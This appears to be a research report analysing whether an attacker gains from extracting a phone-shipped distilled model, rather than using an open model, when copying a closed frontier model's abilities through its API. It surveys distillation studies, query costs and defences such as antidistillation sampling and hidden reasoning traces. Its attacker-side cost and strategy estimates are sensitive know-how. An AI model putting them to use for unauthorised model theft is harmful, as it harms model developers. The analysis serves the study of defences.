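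In the last column, by contrast, the student with the matching teacher revealed the most about reviewers' gender and age, which are unrelated to the task the attacker wanted to copy. Its lead over the next student was only 0.7 points on one dataset. This is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that a close relation between teacher and student helps transfer incidental information without making the student better at the task.

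Both experiments use old models with very small outputs. A rating or a choice between three labels carries little information beyond the label, and Krishna and colleagues lost less than a point when they used only the teacher's most likely label instead of its probabilities. A modern chat model writes thousands of tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand or more, so its outputs contain much more that a related student might pick up and an unrelated one might miss.

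### Which pairs of models pass on a trait

Research on subliminal learning tests incidental transfer directly. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a favourite animal, had it write lists of numbers and fine-tuned student models on the lists. The preference passed between copies of the same model, such as GPT-4.1 nano, but generally not between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which started from the same initial weights, according to an OpenAI developer. The theorem about shared starting weights would predict this pattern.

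Tang and colleagues later changed one shared property at a time, using small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did. The last column of the table gives the median rise in that probability among the successful runs, in percentage points.

| Relation between teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise |
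|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
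| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every kind of pair passed on the preference more often than chance. In Pythia, pairs that shared only their initial weights kept part of the advantage that same-model pairs had. In OLMo, such pairs did no better than pairs that shared neither weights nor training text.

An extracted student is most like the pairs of Pythia models of different sizes, which share a developer and training text but can't share weights. An open model from another company is more like the pairs of Pythia with OLMo. The two kinds of pair gave very similar results, which gives no sign that belonging to the same family is enough to strengthen transfer, though the comparison is imperfect because nobody distilled the smaller Pythia model from the larger one. Transfer between different Pythia models also tended to be strongest after long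 training that had damaged the student's general language ability, and an attacker would want to avoid that damage.

Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues tested 30 pairs of different models this way, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, and a preference for bears transferred in 26. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from the unrelated teacher than from a teacher built from the student's own base model.

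Much of this transfer may not require a hidden connection between the models. A teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, and any student trained on those probabilities can learn from them. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, though some still passed between copies of the same model.

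How much a student picked up also depended on its own training. Tang and colleagues saved copies of each model at different stages of pretraining and used them as both teachers and students. Teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference on to students from much later in training, but students from step 2,000 acquired almost nothing, even from late teachers with a stronger preference. In the number-list experiments, multiplying one factor for the teacher by another for the student, with a correction for how close the two stages were, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer between stages of the same Pythia model. A well-trained open model may therefore pick up at least as much as a model more closely related to the teacher.

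Acquiring a favourite animal also requires very little learning. Each of these students could already write "bear", and a slight change to its weights made the word more likely. The spread of preferences is therefore a poor guide to how fast an extracted student would gain its teacher's abilities.

### Skills, facts and what a starting model already stores

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) measured abilities instead of preferences. (This is a different Tang from the one who led the Pythia experiments.) They fine-tuned their teachers from the student's own weights, which made teacher and student far more closely related than any shipped student and the model behind an API are likely to be.

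Tang and Yang used invented facts to be sure what each model knew. Each fact was a table of 100 random entries, each giving the output digit for a pair of input digits. The tables followed no rule, so a model could answer only if it had memorised the entry. The student learned 20 tables and never saw another five. It also learned to apply tables in a chain, such as $((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d$, where each step uses the previous result. It did not learn to handle branches, such as $(a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$, where it has to hold one result while working out another. They then trained one teacher on the five missing tables and another on branching problems.

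The student wrote its own solutions and the teacher supplied probabilities at each token. Averaged over four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems with shapes they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for students of a teacher with no extra skill. Students of the teacher with the extra facts correctly answered only 13.1% of questions about those facts, even with identical starting weights.

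The reason lies mainly in the loss. Tang and Yang's standard method used the reverse KL divergence, which weights each disagreement by the student's probability $q$. The forward KL divergence weights it by the teacher's probability $p$:

$$\text{reverse} = \sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{p_v}, \qquad \text{forward} = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

Suppose the correct next digit is 8. The teacher gives 8 a probability of 0.991 and every other digit 0.001, while the student gives 3 a probability of 0.991 and every other digit 0.001. Forward KL pushes the student's logit for 8 up by 0.99. Reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.014, because the student hardly ever writes 8. Reverse KL also pushes up the logit of every wrong digit except 3 by 0.007, so the student gets little indication of which digit is right.

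For two of the models, Tang and Yang changed the loss and then the source of the text. The table gives accuracy on the five new facts.

| Loss and source of text | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, student's text | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Forward KL, student's text | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Forward KL, teacher's text | 54.05% | 93.00% |

The paper's title could therefore mislead readers interested in API attacks. An attacker who fine-tunes on text sampled from an API minimises a noisy version of forward KL on the teacher's text. This is the setting in the last row, where facts did transfer. The form of reverse KL tested here needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student has written, which API customers can't normally get.

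The facts a starting model already stores still matter, because facts and skills need different amounts of data. Practice on some branching problems prepared students for shapes they had not seen, but questions about one table could not reveal the entries in another. If real knowledge works the same way, an attacker can teach a student a general way of solving problems from a limited set of purchased answers but has to buy many facts one by one. It would then make sense to start from a model that already stores the facts missing from the new data.

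This consideration is stronger if the attacker uses a method that rewards the student for its own answers, such as the discriminator method of Ye and colleagues. A student that never writes the right fact can't earn a reward for it, so it would probably need fine-tuning on the teacher's text first. Without that step, the student may learn few of the teacher's facts, as Tang and Yang's test on real questions shows. They fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about events and facts that became public in 2026, until it answered 84.6% correctly. With reverse KL, a Qwen3-4B student went from 11.3% to 9.6% on those questions, even though they were also the distillation prompts. A separate teacher trained on mathematics raised the student's score on competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%.

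An extracted student would have an advantage if its developer had used the frontier teacher to train it on facts that open models lack. But larger models can generally store more facts, which is another reason to choose a larger open model.

### An earlier round of fine-tuning

An extracted student has usually already learned to follow instructions. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how such preparation affects distillation. The teacher was Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned on Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,000 instructions with answers. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, which began distillation either straight from pretraining or after ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions.

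The student with earlier fine-tuning had a higher average score across five benchmarks at most training set sizes from 10,000 examples upward. Its lead shrank as the data grew, and the two students scored almost the same with all 939,000 examples, much as in the invented curves with equal floors.

The test favors the prepared student because its earlier fine-tuning amounted to two more passes through the data, so some of its lead may come only from longer training. An attacker also doesn't need to start from a raw model. Developers of open small models normally publish a version that already follows instructions, so an attacker could get much of the lead that Liu and colleagues measured by downloading that version for free.

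Another part of the study resembles distilling an extracted student from its original teacher again. Since the 70B teacher and the prepared student had learned from the same instructions, the student had little left to gain. Its distillation loss started low and fluctuated without falling further. On the full dataset, the average score was 51.5 with distillation and 51.6 without. When Liu and colleagues switched the teacher to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had learned from a larger and more varied dataset, the score rose by about 4 points.

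Liu and colleagues also trained students on three narrow tasks, which allows a comparison between the effects of starting model size and extra teacher data. Each student first learned from about 1,000 human-written examples. In the fuller version, it learned from 100,000 examples written by a 70B teacher and was then distilled from that teacher on the human-written examples.

| Task | 1B, human data only | 8B, human data only | 1B with teacher data | 8B with teacher data |
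|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese–English translation | 68.0 | 82.9 | 78.7 | 83.6 |
| Dialogue summarisation | 37.0 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| School science questions | 26.7 | 78.0 | 70.3 | 85.7 |

The teacher's data closed about two-thirds of the gap between the sizes on each task, but the larger student still scored higher on every task, by 15 points on the science questions. On translation and science, the 1B student trained on all 100,000 examples scored lower than the 8B student trained on none. On summarisation it scored higher, so a small model with plenty of good data can outperform a large one without it. But an attacker with 100,000 answers can train either model on them, and the larger one then does better.

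### Copying the teacher's weights

Some researchers build a student by copying layers from its teacher, and they find that the teacher's weights help a lot. This seems promising for an attacker with an extracted student, though the size of the benefit depends heavily on the alternative starting point.

In *The Privileged Students*, Wibowo, Solorio and Aji (2024) used XLM-R and mDeBERTa, two multilingual relatives of BERT. They fine-tuned a 12-layer teacher on three tasks (recognising what a user wants, judging the sentiment of tweets, and finding names in text). They trained 6-layer students starting from random weights, from alternate layers of the public model before fine-tuning, or from alternate layers of the fine-tuned teacher. The scores are F1 averaged over both models and all three tasks.

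| Starting weights | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| Public model | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 73.4 | 75.3 |

With distillation, starting from a copy of the teacher's weights instead of random ones added 15.0 points, while starting from the public model's weights added 14.4. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from public pretraining, and the teacher's private fine-tuning added only about 0.7 points.

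That small advantage came almost entirely from the tweets, where the teacher's weights scored 1.7 points higher for XLM-R and 2.0 points higher for mDeBERTa. The tweets had the least training data, about 1,800 examples per language. On the other two tasks the difference was half a point or less, and the public weights were very slightly ahead on finding names. This again suggests that special starting weights help most when new data are scarce.

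Starting weights made a much bigger difference outside the training data. Wibowo and colleagues trained students on some languages and tested them on others. Students that started with copied teacher weights scored 62.3 on average, while those that started with random weights scored 22.3. Training had not overwritten what the copied layers encoded about the other languages, as the theory suggests for tasks that an attacker's queries don't cover. The test didn't include students that started with a public model's weights, but they would probably have kept much of the same knowledge because the public models are also multilingual.

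Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues (2025), in *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages*, found a similar pattern when they made compact models for Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. Students that started with copied teacher layers did nearly as well without distillation as with it, while students that started from random weights did much worse. When they later reduced the network's width too, the student from the previous step was a better teacher than the original model. They suggest the gap between the original and so small a student was too large.

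Copying part of the teacher can also produce a worse student than starting from nothing. Cruz and Aji (2025), in *Extracting General-use Transformers for Low-resource Languages via Knowledge Distillation*, distilled a multilingual version of BERT into a smaller model for Tagalog. When they copied the teacher's embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) into an otherwise blank student, its F1 score on finding names fell from 0.807 to 0.760. Keeping the copied embeddings fixed during distillation raised it only to 0.766. They suggest that the teacher's embeddings were arranged to serve about a hundred languages, which did not suit a student that needed only one. The result comes from a single task, and copying embeddings is different from copying whole layers.

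An extracted student is less like its teacher than any of these copies are. The students in Wibowo and colleagues' main test contained the teacher's layers at full width and then learned from that same teacher. A phone model is usually a separate, narrower network that may contain none of its teacher's weights. Width alone makes a large difference. When Wibowo and colleagues halved the students' width and copied evenly spaced pieces of each layer, the advantage over students that started from random weights dropped from about 15 points to 4.

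Some shipped students may contain weights from a larger model, if the developer made them by pruning or nesting. Even for these students, the fairest guide to an attacker's choice is the comparison between starting from the teacher's weights and starting from the public model's. Starting from the teacher's weights gave an advantage of around 2 points on a small dataset and close to zero on larger ones. The public model in those experiments was the teacher's direct ancestor, so it was more closely related to the teacher than Gemma, Llama or Qwen would be to most frontier models. The teacher's extra training was only a round of fine-tuning on one task, and a frontier developer's private training adds far more than that.

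### When the teacher's text is designed to do harm

A company can also try to make its outputs bad training material, and a starting model that resembles the company's own models could then be a disadvantage. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to choose tokens so that a teacher's reasoning traces remain useful to a reader but teach a student less. The company can't see the attacker's model, so it uses a stand-in called the proxy student. At each step, the method estimates how training on each possible token would affect the proxy and makes the more harmful tokens more likely.

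In the experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the proxy was a smaller Qwen model, and the student was a Llama model. The student still did worse on mathematics problems than a Llama student trained on ordinary samples from the teacher, when teacher accuracy was similar. The harm therefore carried over to a different model family, so an attacker could not count on avoiding it by starting from an unrelated open model.

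An extracted student might be more vulnerable to this defence than an open model. A company that ships a phone model already has the weights an attacker would extract, and could use them as the proxy. The defence would then be tailored to the exact weights the attacker starts from. If the attacker started from an open model, the defence would have to rely on the harm carrying over from the proxy to that model.

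## Published distillations from API text

The best-known projects that trained a student on a closed model's text all started from open models, mostly Llama and Qwen, and none tried an extracted student. Several varied either the starting model or the teacher's data while keeping the other fixed. Those comparisons show roughly how much of a distilled model's score depends on the starting model.

### Alpaca and the limits of broad imitation

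Stanford researchers set the pattern in March 2023 with *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani et al., 2023). They gave 175 human-written instructions to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it write more and answer them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost under $100. Five team members then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's in a blind test, in which Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

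LLaMA-7B was trained only to continue text, so it might well have followed a question with more questions. Alpaca's 52,000 short examples trained it to answer instead. The content of its answers probably came mostly from pretraining, since the examples cover very little of what people ask about. Open instruction-following models already have this first large improvement, so it gives an extracted student no advantage over them.

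The near tie also depended on how the team measured success. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their first results looked as good as Alpaca's. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, more imitation data helped the students little and sometimes made them worse, while starting from a larger model clearly helped. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowd workers often missed the students' factual mistakes.

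Imitation data sometimes raised and sometimes lowered models' scores on Natural Questions, a test built from real Google searches. ChatGPT answered 31% of the questions correctly.

| Starting model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 targeted questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The broad conversations lowered both models' scores. The targeted set, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, raised the smaller model's score by 5 points and the 13B model's by 7. The larger model led by 3 to 5 points in every column, so on this narrow task, training on a few thousand cheap answers helped slightly more than nearly doubling the model's size. Although LLaMA had no special relation to ChatGPT, the 13B student closed 7 of the 11 points between it and its teacher.

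These models are old, and a modern small model has far more knowledge than LLaMA-7B had. But the distinction between broad imitation and targeted skills still seems to hold. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article carrying a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can help keep selected skills in smaller systems.

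### Letting the student's failures choose the questions

An attacker who wants to use targeted data needs a way to find the right targets. In *Lion*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the student's own failures. They first fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers to Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. ChatGPT then scored its own answer and the student's answer to each instruction twice, with the order swapped the second time. An instruction counted as hard if the student trailed by at least one point on average. Many of the hard instructions involved mathematics or code.

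ChatGPT then wrote new instructions resembling the hard ones, and an equal number resembling the easy ones so that the student would not forget what it could already do. Three rounds of 6,000 new instructions brought the total to 70,000.

Jiang and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter Lion beat Vicuna-13B by 55.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 16.7% on AGIEval, a set of exam questions. These are relative differences, not percentage points. Vicuna's makers also started from LLaMA-13B and trained it on a similar number of examples, which were ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The choice of training questions therefore probably explains much of the difference.

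Some of it may come from the scoring, which took the first capital letter of a response as the model's choice. If it worked exactly as described, it would have taken "The answer is B" as a choice of T and marked it wrong. Vicuna, which was trained on chatty conversations, may have lost marks this way.

The 70,000 examples also understate how often the method queries the teacher. Scoring 52,000 instructions twice takes 104,000 calls in the first round alone.

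Any starting model can guide queries in this way, because the attacker needs only to run the student and compare its answers with the teacher's. This works as well with a Llama or Qwen model as with an extracted student. The method should even shrink the extracted student's head start, because it trains the open model on the tasks where the open model fails, including those where the extracted student already succeeds.

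### A thousand examples

*s1* (2025) is the strongest published case for small amounts of teacher data. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model. Google's API returned the model's full traces at the time. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

The team chose the 1,000 examples from about 59,000 questions, most of them in mathematics and science, after obtaining a Gemini trace for each. They dropped examples with formatting problems and questions that either of two Qwen models (7B and 32B) could already answer. The second filter is a simpler form of Lion's idea. From the rest, they picked questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

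They trained the same model on other selections to see which of these choices mattered. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
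| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for variety only | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

On MATH500, training on a thousand random examples produced 6.6 of the 9.0 points gained from a thousand carefully selected ones. Careful selection appears to matter much more on AIME, but the difference there is only four problems, each worth 3.3 points. The model trained on all 59,000 examples solved one more AIME problem than the model trained on the selected thousand, and its training took over 50 times as much computing.

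The team then raised the AIME score to 56.7 without further training by appending the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its reasoning too early. The model often went on to find and correct a mistake, so it evidently had some of the necessary mathematics already.

That fits Muennighoff and colleagues' explanation for why so few examples sufficed. Qwen had already seen a great deal of reasoning in its trillions of pretraining tokens, and the thousand traces taught it to use that ability at length by trying an approach, checking it and starting again if it failed. A thousand problems could hardly have taught it much new mathematics.

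If the ability comes from pretraining, the same examples should do much less for a model with weaker pretraining. *LIMO* (2025), a similar project with about 800 examples, tested this on two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models from different generations. The student that started from Qwen2.5 solved around 60% of AIME problems, while the one that started from Qwen1.5 solved around 10%. The developer, size and new data were the same, so the difference came from the starting weights.

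The newer Qwen may also have been trained on some of the test problems, because AIME 2024 took place seven months before Qwen2.5 came out and people discuss its problems online. Such contamination would exaggerate the difference, though it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

A second prediction is that a strong teacher should not always be necessary. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) found support for this in financial reasoning. A model trained on its own outputs scored the same as students of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a strong Chinese model. This suggests that the teacher's text mostly drew out what the starting model could already do. The study covers only one field and comes from CTGT, which sells such specialised models.

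Yu and colleagues also checked whether the students had picked up their teacher's political censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash censored its answers to questions sensitive in China about 45 points more than its answers to matched control questions. The models trained on its output stayed at the level of the unmodified American base model. The finance text evidently passed on skill in finance and very little else, as one would also expect from research on subliminal learning between unrelated models.

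Distillation can do more than draw out abilities the starting model already has. Tang and Yang's student models learned to solve branching problems that they could not solve before. Much larger datasets have also taken models of s1's size well beyond s1's score on hard mathematics. With a few thousand examples, though, the outcome seems to depend mostly on the starting model's pretraining.

That could favour an extracted student, since a company's private training data may be better than any open model's. But s1 and LIMO both used 32-billion-parameter models, and a phone model has a fraction of that capacity. Researchers who are free to choose tend to start with a large model. *Κίνα* (2026), an account of the Reuters review in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, describes a study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o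 mini translate them, and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

### One dataset and six starting models

In January 2025, DeepSeek came closest to a natural experiment on the effect of the starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes fine-tuning six open models on about 800,000 examples written with the help of the company's reasoning model, R1. About 600,000 of the examples involved reasoning, and the students had no reinforcement learning afterwards. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this was authorised distillation, but the students learned only from text. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and the last row shows R1 for comparison.

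| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

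After training on the same data, the 7B Qwen led the similarly sized 8B Llama by 5.1 points on AIME and 3.7 on MATH500. The two were level on science, and Llama led by 2.0 points on programming.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a specialist model trained on a large extra collection of mathematical text, whereas Llama-3.1-8B is a general model. The two also have different developers, tokenisers and pretraining data. The specialist training alone could explain Qwen's small lead in mathematics.

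That specialist training makes the result more useful here because it gave Qwen a large head start. In the Qwen team's 2024 report on its mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 55% on the full MATH test and Llama-3.1-8B about 20%. After 800,000 examples, that lead of around 35 points shrank to less than 4 on MATH500, a subset of the same test. The procedures differed, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. An extracted student is unlikely to start with a larger lead over the best open models than a mathematics specialist has over a general model in mathematics.

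Llama might still need many more examples to gain the last 3.7 points, and DeepSeek did not publish scores at intermediate amounts of data that would show how many.

Parameter count mattered far more than model family. With the same examples, the 7B Qwen scored almost twice as high on AIME as the 1.5B Qwen, and the 14B Qwen gained another 14 points, although it had no specialist training in mathematics. Gains slowed beyond 14B. The 32B Qwen and the 70B Llama finished within about 3 points of each other on every test, so at the top of the range, choosing a good family helped about as much as doubling the size.

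None of the six starting models descended from R1 or shared its architecture, but the 32B Qwen still came within 7.2 points of R1 on AIME and 3.0 on MATH500. A 32B starting model closely related to R1 could have scored at most that much higher without surpassing R1. The 7B model had more room to improve, trailing R1 by 24.3 points on AIME, but much of that gap is probably due to its size, since larger Qwen models closed most of it with the same data.

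DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B without a teacher, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and the model scored 47.0 on AIME. The same starting model scored 72.6 after training on R1's examples. So the teacher's examples improved the model much more than reinforcement learning did, at least with the amount of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek ran. The s1 student, trained on only 1,000 examples, scored between the two, but it had a different starting model and teacher.

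Collecting a dataset like DeepSeek's from a closed API would cost an attacker much more than s1's did. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that a sample of R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens each. At that length, 600,000 traces contain about 3.7 billion tokens, which would cost $37,000 to $184,000 at an assumed price of $10 to $50 per million tokens. An attacker with that budget could easily train a 32B open model instead of a phone model.

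### GPT-5 as the teacher

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. More recently, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. They tested the students on held-out chat prompts and on three sets of instructions from other sources. The table gives the average over those three sets, on which GPT-5-Chat scored 49.8.

| Starting model | Before distillation | After plain fine-tuning | After the discriminator method |
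|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |

Plain fine-tuning on 200,000 GPT-5 answers barely changed the Qwen models' general chat scores and raised the Llama models' scores by less than a point. The 14B Qwen scored higher before any distillation than all the smaller models did after plain fine-tuning, so using a larger open model helped more than fine-tuning a smaller one on these answers.

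Ye and colleagues found that a 14B Qwen shared more short word sequences with its teacher after plain fine-tuning than after the discriminator method, but the fine-tuned student scored lower. An extracted student may sound like its teacher from the start, but similar wording is evidently a poor sign of quality.

The discriminator method improved all five models by 1.5 to 2.3 points on the three outside sets. The gains were about equal across model families and sizes, and the gap between the best and worst models narrowed only from 3.5 points to 3.1. The models also stayed in nearly the same order, since only the 3B Llama gained much on the models ahead of it.

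One of the study's smaller experiments is directly relevant to an extracted student. The discriminator method normally begins with a warm-up, one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Without it, the discriminator can too easily tell the student's writing from the teacher's, and the student gets little useful feedback. When the researchers skipped the warm-up for the 7B Qwen, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7 on the main test and from 50.0 to 49.7 on the others.

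An extracted student that already writes like its teacher might not need the warm-up. But the warm-up uses answers the attacker must buy anyway for the rest of the method, so skipping it would save a few hours of computing but no queries. Even an attacker who started from Qwen and skipped the warm-up would lose only about a point.

These scores are rough. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer for each prompt and then scored the student's answer against it. The 14B Qwen scored 1.2 points higher than GPT-5-Chat on the outside sets, but few people would conclude that it is the better model.

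The method is affordable. Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* reports that the 14B run took 30 hours on 16 GPUs. Each answer was at most 1,536 tokens long, so 200,000 of them would cost no more than $3,000 to $15,000 at the same assumed prices. Baseten, which sells computing for training models, repeated the method on a smaller scale with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. This run used about 20,000 examples and took 10 to 12 hours on eight GPUs.

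GPT-4o again did the scoring. The finished student beat a version that had only gone through the warm-up, and GPT-5.2 scored higher than both. Baseten's result confirms that the method can work with a tenth of the data, but Baseten tried only one starting model, so the result doesn't show how much that choice matters. It does show that an attacker loses little convenience by using an open model, since Qwen3-4B is about the size of a phone model and works with standard training software.

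### Students that cannot see the reasoning

GPT-5-Chat answers directly, while R1 and the early Gemini model showed their reasoning. When a reasoning model's traces are hidden, the remaining text can be bad training material for a student.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different kinds of output from reasoning models. Qwen's score on MATH500 fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on only R1's final answers, even though R1 is far better at mathematics.

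Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developer had optimised it for MATH500, so almost any further training would disturb what it had learned. Training on a teacher's short final answers also teaches a small model to skip reasoning steps it needs. Either explanation could apply to an extracted student, which its developer has tuned carefully for particular uses. An attacker who trains it on answers without the reasoning steps may damage it before improving it.

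The same researchers had more success with synthetic reasoning traces, which stand in for the teacher's hidden ones. The table gives results with GPT-5.4 mini as the closed teacher. JEEBench is a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Starting model | Test | Comparison training data | Score with comparison data | Score with synthetic traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | JEEBench | Traces from a weak 1.5B reasoning model | 19.7% | 31.6% |
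| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 16.4% | 52.4% |

Much of the 36-point gain in the Llama result may come from avoiding damage to the model rather than improving it. Meta reported about 52% for the untouched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the full MATH test. If that figure carries over to MATH500 and to this way of testing, training on summaries and answers severely damaged the model's math ability, while training on synthetic traces left it about where it began. The untouched model is the baseline that matters to an attacker, who can always use it without further training.

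The results suggest that a teacher's text is less useful when its reasoning is hidden, but still has some value. They involve two open models from families unrelated to GPT-5.4 mini. Neither row tests both models on the same task with the same data, so the results don't show which was the better starting point.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal experiment on whether cybersecurity skills pass from teacher to student, and on the value of the teacher's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained two students, both starting from the same pretrained model, on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer can see. The other had the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

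After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better than the one that had seen only visible outputs, according to the Spanish newspaper OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI then trained both students further, using reinforcement learning according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OKdiario reports that the student with the exact traces then led only when the models could use the largest amount of computing tested for their answers, and trailed the other student when they had less.

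OpenAI still concluded that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of dangerous skills, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The mixed result after reinforcement learning is easier to believe because it runs against that interest.

The most relevant result for an extracted student is that the lead from exact traces after fine-tuning became a deficit at lower computing budgets once both students had gone through reinforcement learning. Exact traces are about the best training text a student could have, and a lead from special starting weights might reverse in the same way. A serious attacker would probably use reinforcement learning, because it needs no further answers from the teacher if solutions can be checked automatically, as with code that passes its tests. A comparison that stopped after fine-tuning could therefore overstate how useful the extracted student is.

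OpenAI kept the student fixed and varied the teacher's text. Training a shipped model and an open one on the same text would directly measure the advantage of starting from the shipped model. A company that ships a student and also runs its teacher's API could run this experiment without extracting anything, because it already has both sets of weights.

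## The models that are shipped, and their open equivalents

Some shipped students have a related open model that anyone may download. Extracting one of these students can add only the changes its developer made to the open model before putting it on devices. For the others, the value of extraction depends largely on how they compare with other companies' open models and how closely they are related to the large model the attacker wants to imitate.

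### Gemini Nano

Google's first phone models fit the definition of a shipped student. According to the company's December 2023 report on the original Gemini family, Google distilled both versions of Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, from larger Gemini models. Google did not release the weights.

A stronger open model of about the same size as the larger Nano came out within months. Google reported that the larger Nano scored about 56% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. In April 2024 Microsoft reported about 69% for Phi-3-mini, which anyone could download. Trail of Bits' *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024) treats the two as similar in size, at 3.25 and 3.8 billion parameters. Each company ran its own tests, and Microsoft's textbook-like training data may have helped Phi most on exam questions. But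 a gap of 13 points makes it doubtful that an extracted Nano ever had more general knowledge than the best open model.

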